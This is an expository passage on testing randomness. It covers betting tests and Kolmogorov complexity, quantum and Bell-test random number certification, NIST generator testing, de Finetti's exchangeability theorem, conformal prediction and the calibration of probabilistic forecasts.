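Statisticians often avoid prior credences by choosing a test before they see the data. For 100 tosses, we might decide to reject the claim that the coin is fair if it lands heads fewer than 35 or more than 65 times. A fair coin has about a 0.2 per cent chance of failing this test.

The timing of a test matters, because anyone who has already seen a jumbled sequence can devise a test that only that sequence fails. Vitányi points out in *Randomness* that classical probability theory gives no basis for challenging an outcome after it has happened. To challenge 100 heads, we would have had to place a side bet on that outcome beforehand.

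Such bets make good tests in general. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, argues that anyone who stands behind a claim about probabilities must be willing to accept any bet that is fair according to that claim. Suppose a sceptic starts with £1 and bets at even odds on the output of a supposedly fair source, never staking more than they have. If their capital reaches £100, they reject the claim. When the source really is fair, this happens with probability at most 1/100:

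1. Let p be the probability that the capital reaches £100 within some fixed number of bets, and suppose that the sceptic stops betting if it does.
2. Every bet is fair, so the sceptic's expected capital at the end is still £1.
3. With probability p the sceptic finishes with at least £100, and otherwise with at least nothing, so the expected capital is at least £100 × p.
4. Therefore 100p is at most 1, and p is at most 1/100.

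The limit is the same however many bets the sceptic makes, so they can watch the results and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test does not allow this. Someone who recalculates after every toss, and stops as soon as the result looks significant at the 1 per cent level, will, with probability one, eventually reject the hypothesis that a fair coin is fair.

Staking everything on heads each time turns £1 into £128 after seven heads, but a single tail ends the test. A sceptic who suspects a milder bias can stake a fifth of their capital on heads at each toss, which multiplies the capital by 1.2 for heads and by 0.8 for tails. If 138 of 230 tosses (60 per cent) land heads, £1 grows to about £103.

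These numbers are also likelihood ratios. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads makes each head 1.2 times as probable as a fair coin does, and each tail 0.8 times as probable, so the sceptic's capital is the factor by which the record favours the biased coin over the fair one. Likewise, someone who always stakes everything on heads has a capital of 2^n after n heads, the factor by which n heads favour a two-headed coin over a fair one.

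Laplace's comparison of causes and the betting test use the same number in different ways. After 20 heads, the gambler who stakes everything has over £1 million and can reject fairness at a significance level below one in a million. Someone who began with a one-in-a-million credence in a two-headed coin is still undecided. These results are compatible because the significance level measures how often a fair coin would produce such a run, and should not be read as the probability that this coin is fair, which is what the second person is judging.

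### Betting on every simple pattern

A test fixed in advance seems useless for detecting patterns that nobody thought of. Gács gives an example from Leonid Levin. A ruling party's share of the vote in 30 consecutive elections always begins 0.99, and the third decimal digits from every second election, taken in order, are the digits of π. In honest elections, each of these digits would be about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the probability that all 15 match π would be about 1 in 10^15. But any other sequence of 15 digits would have been just as improbable, and nobody would have bet on π beforehand.

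The solution goes back to Laplace's other explanation, that regular strings are extremely rare compared with irregular ones, so we can afford to bet on all the simple patterns at once. Suppose that before tossing a coin we list a thousand patterns, such as all heads, alternation and the digits of π, and stake a thousandth of £1 on each. If the coin then follows any of them for 100 tosses, we win more than £10^27. This is only a thousand times less than we would have won if we had known which pattern to expect and staked the whole £1 on it.

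Kolmogorov complexity extends the list to every pattern that a program can produce. If K(x) is the length of the shortest prefix-free program for x, we stake a fraction 1/2^K(x) of our £1 on each string x of n digits. These fractions add up to at most 1, so we can afford all the bets together. When x turns up, we receive

2^(n − K(x)) pounds.

The more we can compress the string, the more we win. Gács calls this bet a universal test because, up to a constant factor, it pays at least as much as any other bet whose payoffs a program can approximate from below.

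He also shows that the payoff is a likelihood ratio. It compares the fair coin with a hypothesis that gives each string x a probability of about 1/2^K(x), which makes simple strings much more probable than complex ones. Judging a string by its compressibility is therefore a way of comparing hypotheses, with a standard rival to the fair coin for people who have no particular one in mind.

Kolmogorov complexity, K, is not much help with Laplace's own example. It does not make "Constantinople" simpler than most other orderings of the same letters, and we suspect deliberate arrangement only because we know the name. No program can calculate K, so in practice we also have to use a finite list of patterns. For a record as short as 100 tosses, K depends heavily on the choice of programming language, and knowing how people cheat with coins is probably more useful than having a general measure of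 simplicity.

### Why passing a test proves so little

No finite battery of tests can certify that a record is random. Suppose a program tests strings of a billion digits and rejects only 1 per cent of all such strings. We could write a second program that goes through the strings in order and prints the first one that passes. The search might take far longer than the age of the universe, but it would eventually succeed because 99 per cent of strings pass. That string would pass every test and yet have a short description, consisting of the testing program and a few extra lines.

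Even a truly patternless record need not come from chance, as the baker's map shows. A recording is a more practical example. If someone tosses a coin a million times, stores the results and plays them back later, the sequence is just as hard to compress the second time, but anyone with a copy can predict every result.

Failing a test is much more informative than passing one, because passing favours chance only over rival hypotheses that would probably have failed. A fair coin and a good pseudorandom generator both nearly always pass, so a pass hardly changes the odds between them, and there are too many possible seeds to check whether one of them produces the sequence.

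The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who tests a truly random record may be justified in believing that it is random, but arguably doesn't *know* that it is, because a pseudorandom record would have looked the same. If so, they can't use its randomness to know that chance produced it. Whether they have this knowledge seems to depend on how common pseudorandom records are. We can know that a banknote is real even though forgeries are possible, but we might not know it in a town full of forgeries. Computers produce pseudorandom digits all the time, so the worry is serious for a string of unknown origin.

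Hellman, whom the encyclopedia quotes, concluded that the link between mathematical and physical randomness is "epistemic and only that". An orderly record can be a reason to look for undiscovered causes, but physical randomness does not consist in a lack of order. Lewis's followers would reject "only that", since they think the pattern of all events fixes the chances, but they can agree with Hellman about any single record.

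### Could quantum results ever be evidence of chance?

In *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, Barrett and Huttegger (2020) argue that we may never have any evidence that quantum results are randomly determined, even if we could see infinitely many of them.

Barrett and Huttegger imagine measuring an endless series of particles, each in a state that gives the two possible results a probability of 1/2. On the standard theory, each measurement makes the particle jump at random into one of two states. We should therefore expect the record to be Martin-Löf random, and so also Schnorr random, which is a slightly weaker condition. They then describe a *nonstandard law*, on which we should expect a record that is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random. The fair-coin measure gives all such sequences a total probability of zero, so under this law the results would only seem to be independent.

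No algorithm can tell the two kinds of sequence apart, even if it can look up any digit:

1. Suppose that an algorithm answers "yes" when a Schnorr random sequence is also Martin-Löf random, and only then.
2. Given a Martin-Löf random sequence, it must answer "yes" after a finite time, when it has read only finitely many digits. Suppose that these are all among the first million.
3. Keep the first million digits and replace the rest with a sequence that is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random. The combined sequence is also of this second kind, because the first million digits make no difference to either property.
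4. The algorithm reads the same digits as before and answers "yes" again, this time wrongly.

Barrett and Huttegger accept that a random sequence would be evidence of a random process, but they say we could never have evidence that our sequence is random in the right sense. An open-minded Bayesian should give the nonstandard law some initial credence, and Barrett and Huttegger argue that no amount of data would then count against it. They distinguish this difficulty from the ordinary problem of induction, because it would remain even if we had the complete infinite record.

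The argument does not make all hypotheses equally good. Barrett and Huttegger agree that a simple pattern or the wrong frequencies would count strongly against the standard theory. The argument also has a gap, because their nonstandard law gives no probabilities for finite records, such as ten zeros in a row, and a Bayesian needs these to learn from data. If we add them, they can't all match those of a fair coin, because the probabilities of finite strings determine the probabilities of sets of infinite sequences. Someone who knew both sets of probabilities could compare them on longer and longer records, and if the standard theory were true, their credence in the nonstandard law would, with probability one, shrink towards zero.

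However, no program could calculate the nonstandard probabilities. If one could, we could use them to build a test that Schnorr's definition allows and that the law's own sequences would fail. Barrett and Huttegger are therefore right that people limited to computation could not rule the law out by this method. But those people could not use the law to make predictions either, so it is a less convincing rival.

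Barrett and Huttegger also consider Eagle's account of randomness as unpredictability. On that account we have plenty of evidence of randomness, because physicists have repeatedly failed to improve on the standard quantum probabilities. Barrett and Huttegger object that this makes randomness depend on what people happen to be able to do, while quantum mechanics is supposed to describe the physical world. The objection is reasonable if we want to know what the world is like, but the security of a secret key depends on what other people can predict.

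### Testing random number generators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has one publication on testing a generator's output and another on assessing its physical source. The first, SP 800-22, contains fifteen statistical tests, which examine features such as the number of ones, the lengths of runs and the frequency of particular blocks. Even a perfect source would fail at least one of fifteen independent tests at the 1 per cent level about 14 per cent of the time. Testers therefore run the suite on many sequences and check that the proportion of failures is close to what a perfect source would produce.

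*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the limits of such tests with an imaginary box that prints the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. The digits of π pass all the standard tests, so anyone who did not know how the box worked would take it for an excellent random number generator. Real quantum generators can do worse. Quantis, a commercial device that uses photons, is officially certified as passing standard tests on 1,000 samples of a million bits, but an analysis of about four billion bits found a very small bias and some correlation.

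The second publication, SP 800-90B, requires the designer to explain where the unpredictability comes from and to estimate the source's *min-entropy*, a measure of how hard its output is to guess. If the most likely output has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for each toss of a fair coin and about 0.74 for a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. Testers also estimate min-entropy from the raw output, before any processing that could hide a weak source, and use the lowest estimate. The device must also run checks during operation. If a source is supposed to give 1 bit per digit, an alarm might sound after 21 identical digits in a row, because the chance that the 20 digits after the first all match it is about one in a million.

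The π box might do well in the statistical part of this assessment, but its designer could not honestly explain why the digits were unpredictable. Abbott and colleagues point out that an entropy calculated from output measures randomness only if the process is unpredictable, and no one can verify that directly from the output. The physical explanation is therefore essential, but it is only as reliable as the designer's understanding of the device.

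### Quantum strings against pseudorandom ones

Abbott and colleagues also looked for differences between quantum and pseudorandom strings that ordinary tests might miss. Their quantum device was a superconducting circuit with three energy levels. Ideally, their measurement of the circuit never gives one of its three possible results and gives each of the other two with probability 1/2. A theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, together with later extensions, implies that nothing can have fixed such results in advance, assuming that a fixed result would not depend on which compatible measurements accompany it.

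Researchers collected 80 strings of about 67 million digits from each of six sources: a quantum device, the digits of π and four pseudorandom generators, including Python's. They first measured how evenly blocks of digits occurred. The quantum strings did clearly worse than all the others because of a known bias in the device.

Their other four tests used the strings to check whether numbers are prime. The Solovay–Strassen method does this by picking numbers at random below n. If n is not prime, each pick has at least a 1/2 chance of showing that. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that the method makes no mistakes if the picks come from a long enough string with high enough Kolmogorov complexity. Quantum strings might therefore do better than pseudorandom ones, which have short descriptions. Three of the tests used all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits, which are not prime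 but resemble primes in some ways.

| What the test measured | Quantum strings compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Picks per number needed to expose every Carmichael number | No significant difference |
| Total digits used to expose them all | Different from most sources, but in the opposite direction after swapping 0s and 1s |
| Total digits used, with picks made as in Chaitin and Schwartz's theorem | No significant difference |
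| Failures to expose odd non-primes below 50 | Different from three generators, but from none after the swap |

Swapping all the zeros and ones is a useful check because it reverses a bias without affecting whether a string has a pattern. The difference in the second of these tests reversed with the swap, so bias probably caused it. The last result is harder to interpret, because a difference due to bias should also have reversed, but this one disappeared. Numbers below 50 are also very small for testing a theorem about long strings. Abbott and colleagues report no conclusive evidence of the special properties they were looking for.

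The source with the best claim to be a random process thus produced the least evenly distributed strings. Abbott and colleagues think a small bias matters little in a quantum device, because it makes one result slightly more likely but leaves the results unpredictable, and careful processing can reduce it. In a pseudorandom generator, a similar bias is often a sign of a more serious flaw.

### Randomness from Bell tests

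Experimenters can certify unpredictability without trusting any account of the devices' inner workings. The method requires two separate devices and relies on John Bell's discovery that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that no pair of devices could produce if each one's answers were fixed in advance and did not depend on what the other was asked.

We can think of the experiment as a game between two stations, Alice and Bob. In each round, each station receives a random setting, 0 or 1, and gives an output, also 0 or 1. If both settings are 1, the stations win by giving different outputs. Otherwise, they win by giving the same output.

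Suppose each station has a fixed answer for each setting. Winning every time requires Alice's answer to 0 to match both of Bob's answers, so Bob's two answers must be the same. It also requires Alice's answer to 1 to match Bob's answer to 0 and differ from his answer to 1, so his two answers must be different. Fixed answers therefore lose for at least one of the four combinations of settings and win at most 75 per cent of the time on average. Varying the answers from round to round does not help, because the limit applies to every set of answers. This limit is a form of the CHSH inequality, the best-known *Bell inequality*. Stations that share entangled particles can win about 85.4 per cent of the time.

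If the stations keep winning more often than 75 per cent, and neither can learn the other's setting in time, their outputs can't all come from fixed answers. The winning rate also limits how well an eavesdropper could predict them. Stefano Pironio and colleagues showed in 2010 that, if quantum mechanics is correct and the winning rate is w, the probability of guessing one station's output is at most

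1/2 + 1/2 √(2 − 4(2w − 1)²).

This limit is 1 when w is 0.75, so the eavesdropper might know everything. It falls to about 0.87 when w is 0.8, and to 1/2 at the quantum maximum. *Extensive search of Shannon entropy-based randomness certification protocols* (2025) explains that such a limit comes from the observed settings and outputs alone, without assumptions about how the devices work internally. But the two stations' outputs are usually correlated, so together they contain less than two bits of randomness. *Bell inequalities tailored to optimal global randomness certification* (2026) develops inequalities that avoid this loss.

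Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues built a public service in Boulder, Colorado, that issues random numbers from a Bell test (*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, 2024). A laser and a crystal produce pairs of entangled photons, which travel through optical fibres to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are travelling, a hardware generator at each station chooses one of two settings. Each station records its result before a signal moving at the speed of light could reach it with information about the other station's setting.

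Each run consists of 15 million trials and takes about a minute. The raw results are heavily biased, but a computer can extract 512 almost perfectly uniform bits from them if they contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy. The trials reached this threshold after 10.8 seconds on average, or roughly 3,300 trials for each bit of min-entropy. In the first 40 days, 7,434 out of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and software errors caused most of the failures. Kavuri and colleagues limit the product of the probability of success and the remaining departure from uniformity to 2^-64, or about 1 in 10^19.

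The certification works much like a betting test. Before collecting the data, the team publicly commits to a way of scoring the trials. It then multiplies the scores together and issues numbers only if the product is large enough.

The number of random bits produced in Bell-based experiments has grown rapidly. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) reported 256 bits, uniform to within 0.001, and *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) reported 20,431,465.

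A table of settings and outputs can certify randomness only given facts about the set-up, so the same table may certify it in one set-up and not in another. Kavuri and colleagues assume that no signal travels faster than light, that the choice of settings does not depend on the devices, that their measurements of time and distance are accurate, and that the recording equipment is reliable and secure. *Certified Random Number Generation using Quantum Computers* (2025) describes a quantum computer that reached the maximum violation of the CHSH inequality. This did not certify its bits, because the two "stations" were not far enough apart to stop each one's setting from reaching the other. Two ordinary computers connected by a cable could win every round of the CHSH game.

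The method also needs some randomness to choose the settings, which is why *Device-independent Shannon entropy certification* (2025) classes it as randomness *expansion*. Randomness amplification requires only that the settings be partly unpredictable. But no method works if the settings can be completely predicted by whoever made the devices, or from information stored in the devices.

Even a successful Bell test does not prove that the results came about by chance. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, yet it is consistent with such results because it allows a distant measurement to affect a particle instantly. Bohmians can accept that the results are unpredictable in practice, since nobody can know the particles' positions precisely enough to predict the results or send faster-than-light signals. Landsman goes further in *Randomness? What randomness?* (2019), arguing that the ban on such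 signals is only a statistical law, like the second law of thermodynamics, because sequences of results that are not Martin-Löf random are extremely improbable but still possible.

Someone who rejects chance could instead suppose that the settings are not independent, because events in the distant past coordinated the hardware generators with the photons. No record of settings and outputs could refute this, because elaborate enough coordination could produce any record.

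## Assumptions and forecasts in probabilistic models

Most people who build probabilistic models know less about their source than the designers of a Bell test do. An analyst predicting a basketball player's free throws has a record of hits and misses, and must assume something to predict the next throw from it. The analyst might say that the throws are IID, that the analyst's own probabilities for them are exchangeable, or that the analyst's forecasts are calibrated. These claims are about different things, though they can sound alike.

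"The throws are IID" is a claim about the source. It means that the player has a fixed chance of scoring and that no throw affects another, so it is false if the player tires, whatever the analyst believes. Exchangeability is a symmetry in the analyst's probabilities, which must not depend on the order of the hits and misses. Calibration compares forecasts with results. If the analyst gave each of 200 throws a 70 per cent chance, about 140 should have gone in for the forecasts to be well calibrated.

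The IID assumption is the boldest of the three. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) calls it standard in machine learning and recalls that Leibniz objected to it in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that causes change, so probabilities do too.

### De Finetti's theorem

Probabilities are *exchangeable* if every reordering of a sequence of outcomes has the same probability. For three throws, hit-hit-miss, hit-miss-hit and miss-hit-hit must have the same probability, though hit-hit-hit may have a different one. Every IID model is exchangeable, because reordering the outcomes only changes the order in which their probabilities are multiplied.

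Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and the other with a 0.1 chance, and someone picks one without looking and tosses it repeatedly. The sequences heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 0.09, and reordering a longer sequence does not change its probability either. But a first head makes it likely that the coin is biased towards heads, so the probability of a second head rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

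The repeating chain, which stays in its present state nine times out of ten, is not exchangeable. The string 0011 contains one switch and 0101 contains three, so the first is 81 times as probable as the second.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for infinite sequences, the bag of coins is the general case. If someone's probabilities for an infinite binary sequence are exchangeable, then there is exactly one way of spreading weight over the possible biases θ, written μ, such that any particular string of n outcomes with s ones has probability

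∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) μ(dθ).

The expression inside the integral is the string's probability in IID trials with bias θ, and the integral averages this probability over all biases, weighted by μ. In the example of the bag, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. If μ spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1, the formula yields the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule of Bayes and Laplace. By the theorem, the share of ones also converges with probability one, and μ is the person's own probability distribution for the limit.

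De Finetti concluded that objective chance is superfluous. A believer in chance says that a coin has an unknown bias, which we learn about from frequencies. Someone with exchangeable credences can make all the same calculations while treating "the unknown bias" as shorthand for a long-run frequency they are uncertain about. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that it makes the law of large numbers a theorem about a person's probabilities instead of "a postulate about the world" and makes the underlying assumption explicit.

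The theorem shows that the calculations can do without chance, but not that exchangeable credences are good ones to have. Someone with exchangeable credences about the repeating chain will see equal numbers of ones and zeros and settle on a probability of about 1/2 for the next digit, whatever the last one was. Further observations won't correct this, because exchangeable credences remain exchangeable for the rest of the sequence after any number of observations. De Finetti's followers can reply that the person should have started with a weaker symmetry, such as *Markov exchangeability*, where the probability of a sequence depends only on its first outcome and on how often each kind of step occurs (0 to 0, 0 to 1 and so on). David Freedman proved in 1962 that Markov exchangeable probabilities are mixtures of Markov chains if they also stay the same over time. But we then have to choose between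 symmetries, and the natural way to choose is to ask how the source works.

### Two balls in an urn

De Finetti's theorem fails for sequences of fixed finite length. For example, suppose an urn contains one black ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Black-white and white-black each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable.

No mixture of IID models gives these probabilities. If each draw were independently black with probability θ, the two draws would match with probability

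θ² + (1 − θ)²,

which is never less than 1/2. An average of numbers that are all at least 1/2 is itself at least 1/2, so in any mixture the balls match at least half the time. In the urn, they never match.

The theorem applies only to sequences that can be extended indefinitely while remaining exchangeable, and this one can't be extended even to a third draw. If we added a third draw, again black or white, and all three were exchangeable, no two of them could match, because the first and second never do. But three draws from two colours must include a matching pair.

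With more balls, the difference shrinks. In two draws from an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls, the colours match with probability 49/99, barely below the minimum of 1/2 for a mixture. Persi Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1980 that if k binary outcomes begin an exchangeable sequence of length W, their probabilities are within 4k/W of those given by some mixture of IID models. For ten outcomes out of a million, this bound is 0.00004.

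### How wide the gap can be

For infinite sequences, no statistical test can distinguish the IID assumption from exchangeability. If a test rejects with probability at most 1 per cent under every IID model, it also does so under every exchangeable model, because its probability of rejecting under an exchangeable model is an average of its probabilities under IID models.

Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows how much exchangeability and being IID can differ when the length is fixed. (The "randomness" in the title is an older statistical term for being IID.) If someone shuffles cards numbered from 1 to N and deals them all, the sequence is exchangeable and no number comes up twice. But N independent draws from a single distribution on those numbers will often contain repeats, and the probability that they don't is at most N!/N^N.

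| Number of cards | Largest probability of no repeats under any IID model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 7 | 1 in 163 |
| 18 | 1 in 6 million |
| 52 | 1 in 2 × 10^21 |

The first row is the urn example. Seven cards are enough to reject the IID assumption at the 1 per cent level, and 18 meet particle physicists' standard for announcing a discovery. Vovk also proves that no example can be more extreme, since an event's probability under an exchangeable model is at most N^N/N! times its highest probability under any IID model.

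The gap is much narrower when each trial has only two possible results, but it still exists. A coin of any bias has a probability of at most 2.52 per cent of landing heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 independent tosses. Dealing out a shuffled pack of 500 red and 500 black cards gives an exchangeable sequence that always splits exactly in half. Anyone who had decided in advance to treat an exact half as grounds for rejecting IID at the 5 per cent level would therefore have to conclude that the trials were not IID.

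An earlier theorem of Vovk's explains the difference. Roughly, a finite record looks IID if and only if its order looks exchangeable and its contents, taken in no particular order, look like those of an IID record. The dealt cards meet only the first condition. Exchangeability therefore concerns only the order of the data. As Vovk points out, we can make any data exchangeable by shuffling them, but shuffling doesn't change their contents.

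### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Some methods for IID data need only the assumption that reordering the data doesn't change their joint probability. The best-known is *conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Alex Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s. It gives a set of values that will contain the true one with a stated probability, rather than a single prediction.

Suppose an estate agent tests a formula for predicting house prices on 99 sales that played no part in devising it, and records the size of each error. For the next house, the agent gives a range of the formula's price plus or minus the 95th smallest error. The range will contain the actual price with probability 95 per cent.

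1. Rank all 100 errors, including the new one, from smallest to largest. (Assume that there are no ties.)
2. If the 100 sales are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.
3. The range misses only if the new error is one of the five largest, which has probability 5/100.

The formula doesn't have to be good. A bad formula makes larger errors and so produces wider ranges, but the ranges still miss 5 per cent of the time. The sales don't have to be independent either. They could be the sales of the only 100 houses in a village, in random order, like balls drawn from an urn until it is empty.

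Relying on exchangeability alone limits what the agent can guarantee. With 100 sales, the new error has at least a 1/100 chance of being the largest, so the agent can't guarantee more than 99 per cent without including every possible price. The IID assumption sometimes allows stronger guarantees. Suppose we predict, whenever six draws have produced six different numbers from 1 to 7, that the seventh draw will not produce the missing one. If the draws are IID, the probability that we make this prediction and it fails is at most 1 in 163. If the draws come from seven shuffled cards numbered 1 to 7, the prediction always fails.

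Vovk reports a theorem by Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman that any method valid for IID data can be converted into a conformal one without losing much precision. The exceptions are records that would be peculiar if the data were IID, such as six different numbers out of seven.

The 95 per cent is a probability for the procedure as a whole. The agent could turn it into a long-run frequency by predicting one sale after another and updating the list of errors each time. With a suitable rule for ties, the misses are then independent, and their share tends to 5 per cent. But this long-run result requires exchangeability for sequences of every length, which by de Finetti's theorem implies an IID model or a mixture of IID models.

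### From L* to the Principal Principle

Barrett and Chen proposed L*, a law that requires an infinite series of coin tosses to be Martin-Löf random, but L* alone doesn't imply how confident anyone should be that the next toss will land heads. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen, 2025) uses exchangeability to derive the same level of confidence that Lewis's principle would give.

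1. Suppose that a person's credences about the tosses, on the supposition that L* is true, are exchangeable.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, these credences are a mixture of IID models, and the weights in the mixture are the person's credences about the limiting frequency of heads.
3. L* logically implies that this frequency is 1/2. A coherent person is certain of whatever follows from a supposition, so given L* they must be certain that the frequency is 1/2.
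4. All the weight in the mixture is therefore on θ = 1/2.
5. Given L*, the person's credence in any particular string of n results is 1/2^n. In particular, they have a credence of 1/2 in heads on each toss, and the results of other tosses do not change it.

The ordinary law L, on which the tosses are independent with equal chances, can't replace L* in this argument. L implies that the limiting frequency has a chance of one of being 1/2, but not that it is 1/2. To be certain that it is, we would need the rule that we should have a credence of one in whatever has a chance of one, which is a case of the Principal Principle itself.

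The first premise Barrett and Chen need, that credences are exchangeable given L*, is logically equivalent to their conclusion. Credences that match the fair-coin measure are exchangeable, and the proof establishes the converse. Barrett and Chen respond to the worry that the premise assumes the conclusion by arguing that neither exchangeability nor L* alone implies the principle. De Finetti had exchangeable credences without believing in chance, and someone could accept L* without having exchangeable credences. Both points are correct, but they treat exchangeability and L* separately, while the premise combines them.

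Someone can accept L* and still be certain that the first ten tosses will land heads. Their credences are coherent if they treat all later tosses as fair, and only the premise rules them out.

Barrett and Chen defend the premise as part of inductive reasoning. Scientists assume that Monday's electrons behave like Friday's unless they have evidence to the contrary, and nobody could learn from experience without a similar assumption. This is a good reason to object to the person who singles out the first ten tosses, and it does not mention chance, so the derivation is not circular. But it replaces the question of why credences should match chances with the question of why someone who accepts the law should treat all the tosses alike. Barrett and Chen do not claim that their defence will satisfy a sceptic about induction, and it will not.

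They also allow for people who are unsure which symmetry to adopt and divide their initial credence between, say, IID models and Markov chains. Learning L* then eliminates the chains (except any whose outcomes happen to be independent), while learning the corresponding law for a particular chain eliminates the IID models and gives a Markov version of the principle. But the law does not select the right symmetry by itself, because learning L* would not eliminate "ten heads, then fair tosses" if the person had also given that some initial credence.

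The proof makes little use of Martin-Löf randomness. Its third step uses only the frequency, so a law that only fixed the limiting frequency at 1/2 would work as well. Barrett and Chen acknowledge that the proof depends mainly on the frequency, and they give randomness a supporting role. Because randomness excludes no finite string, it leaves people free to treat all orders alike, which they could not do if the law required heads and tails to alternate. But a law that fixed only the limiting frequency would have the same advantage.

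In a finite world the result is only approximate. A finite version of L* must exclude some strings, such as 1010...10, but allows most rearrangements of them, so credences that were exchangeable before someone learns the law are not quite exchangeable afterwards. The effect is tiny in a large world. With 2^100 tosses and Barrett and Chen's choice of limits, a person's credence in heads on any one toss can differ from 1/2 by at most about 10^-14.

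### Judging forecasts without a model

The statistician Philip Dawid once complained that nearly all of statistics and machine learning assumes "a bag of exchangeable goodies". In 1984 he had proposed a way of judging forecasters that assumes nothing about how the outcomes are generated. In his *prequential* framework (from "predictive" and "sequential"), a forecaster repeatedly announces a probability for the next event and then sees what happens. Dawid's principle is that our assessment of the forecasts should depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes. If one forecaster simulates the atmosphere and another guesses, but they announce the same probabilities every day, they should receive the same score.

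Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, combine this principle with the theory of random sequences. In their first definition, a gambler bets at whatever odds the forecaster announces. If the forecast for rain is p, and the gambler's capital will be V₁ if it rains and V₀ if it doesn't, then the present capital must be

pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀.

This is Ville's martingale with odds that can change every day. The combined record of forecasts and outcomes is *unpredictable* if no betting strategy makes unlimited money from it. This definition considers only strategies whose capital a program can approximate from below.

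Vovk and Shen's second definition, unlike their first, uses a model. A *forecasting system* is a rule that assigns a forecast to every possible list of past outcomes, and so defines a probability measure on infinite sequences. The record is *typical* if some forecasting system agrees with all the forecasts and the outcomes are random relative to its measure. Vovk and Shen prove that a record is unpredictable if and only if it is typical. Beating the forecasts at betting is therefore equivalent to refuting every model that could have produced them, so Dawid's judge can assess the forecasts just as well without a model. If the forecasts come from a computable system, both definitions reduce to Martin-Löf randomness relative to that system's measure.

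The definition has to limit the information available to a test. A good forecaster of the repeating chain says 90 per cent after a 1 and 10 per cent after a 0, so tomorrow's forecast reveals today's outcome. A test given the whole list of forecasts in advance could compute every outcome from it and reject even perfect forecasts. The gambler sees each forecast only when it is time to bet, which avoids the problem.

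In this framework, randomness is a property of forecasts and outcomes together, so a forecaster's success does not show that the outcomes involve chance. A forecaster who always said 50 per cent about the repeating chain would lose to a gambler who bet on repetition, while one who used the right probabilities would not. But a forecaster who knew every outcome beforehand and announced probabilities of 0 or 1 accordingly would also succeed.

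### What calibration is worth

In practice, people usually check calibration, which is simpler than checking whether any gambler could win. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe forecasts as calibrated when they are close to the average realised frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* gives a more general definition, in which forecasts for a set of cases are calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that occur. The usual definition applies this to each group of cases with the same forecast. For example, on days when the forecast chance of rain is 30 per cent, it must rain 30 per cent of the time.

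Calibration is useful because it lets people foresee the total results of a policy. In an example from the same paper, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3, so it makes sense to carry one whenever the forecast is above 25 per cent. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 50 of the days, of which 5 are wet, and a 50 per cent chance on the others, of which 25 are wet. Someone who follows these forecasts gets soaked 5 times and carries an umbrella needlessly 25 times, for a total of 40 units of annoyance, as the forecasts implied.

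Another forecaster says 30 per cent every day. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but anyone who follows them will carry an umbrella every day, at a cost of 70. Forecasts therefore also need to distinguish between cases, a quality statisticians call sharpness or refinement.

Forecasts should also be accurate in different circumstances. *Predictions as statements and decisions* warns that forecasts can do well both when we group days by forecast and when we group them by circumstances, but badly when we group them by both at once. Suppose a forecaster covers two towns and says 30 per cent and 70 per cent equally often in each. The table gives the share of days on which it rained.

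| | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 70% | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coastal town** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Inland town** | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| **Both towns** | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The bottom row is perfect, and so is the last column, because the average forecast in each town is 50 per cent. But the forecasts are worthless on the coast and too cautious inland.

### Calibration by bookkeeping

A forecaster can achieve some kinds of calibration without knowing anything about the source of the outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a very weak standard, that the average forecast be close to the average outcome. A forecaster can meet it by forecasting 0 on the first trial and the previous outcome on every later trial. After T trials, the forecasts add up to the first T − 1 outcomes, so their total differs from the total of all the outcomes by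 at most 1, and the averages differ by at most 1/T.

This holds for every possible sequence. If the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the method assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome on 999 of the first 1,000 trials, yet its average forecast is 0.499, close to the average outcome of 0.5.

The usual standard of calibration, which groups days by forecast, is harder to meet, and Schervish showed in 1985 that no algorithm can guarantee it. The reason resembles Putnam's argument about prediction algorithms. If it rained on every day with a forecast below 50 per cent and on no other days, no method of calculating the forecasts would make them calibrated.

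One way round this is for the forecaster to choose forecasts partly at random, which puts the chance process in the forecaster rather than in the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that this method succeeds with high probability, provided that the weather doesn't depend on the result of the random choice. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) notes that some versions need very little randomisation.

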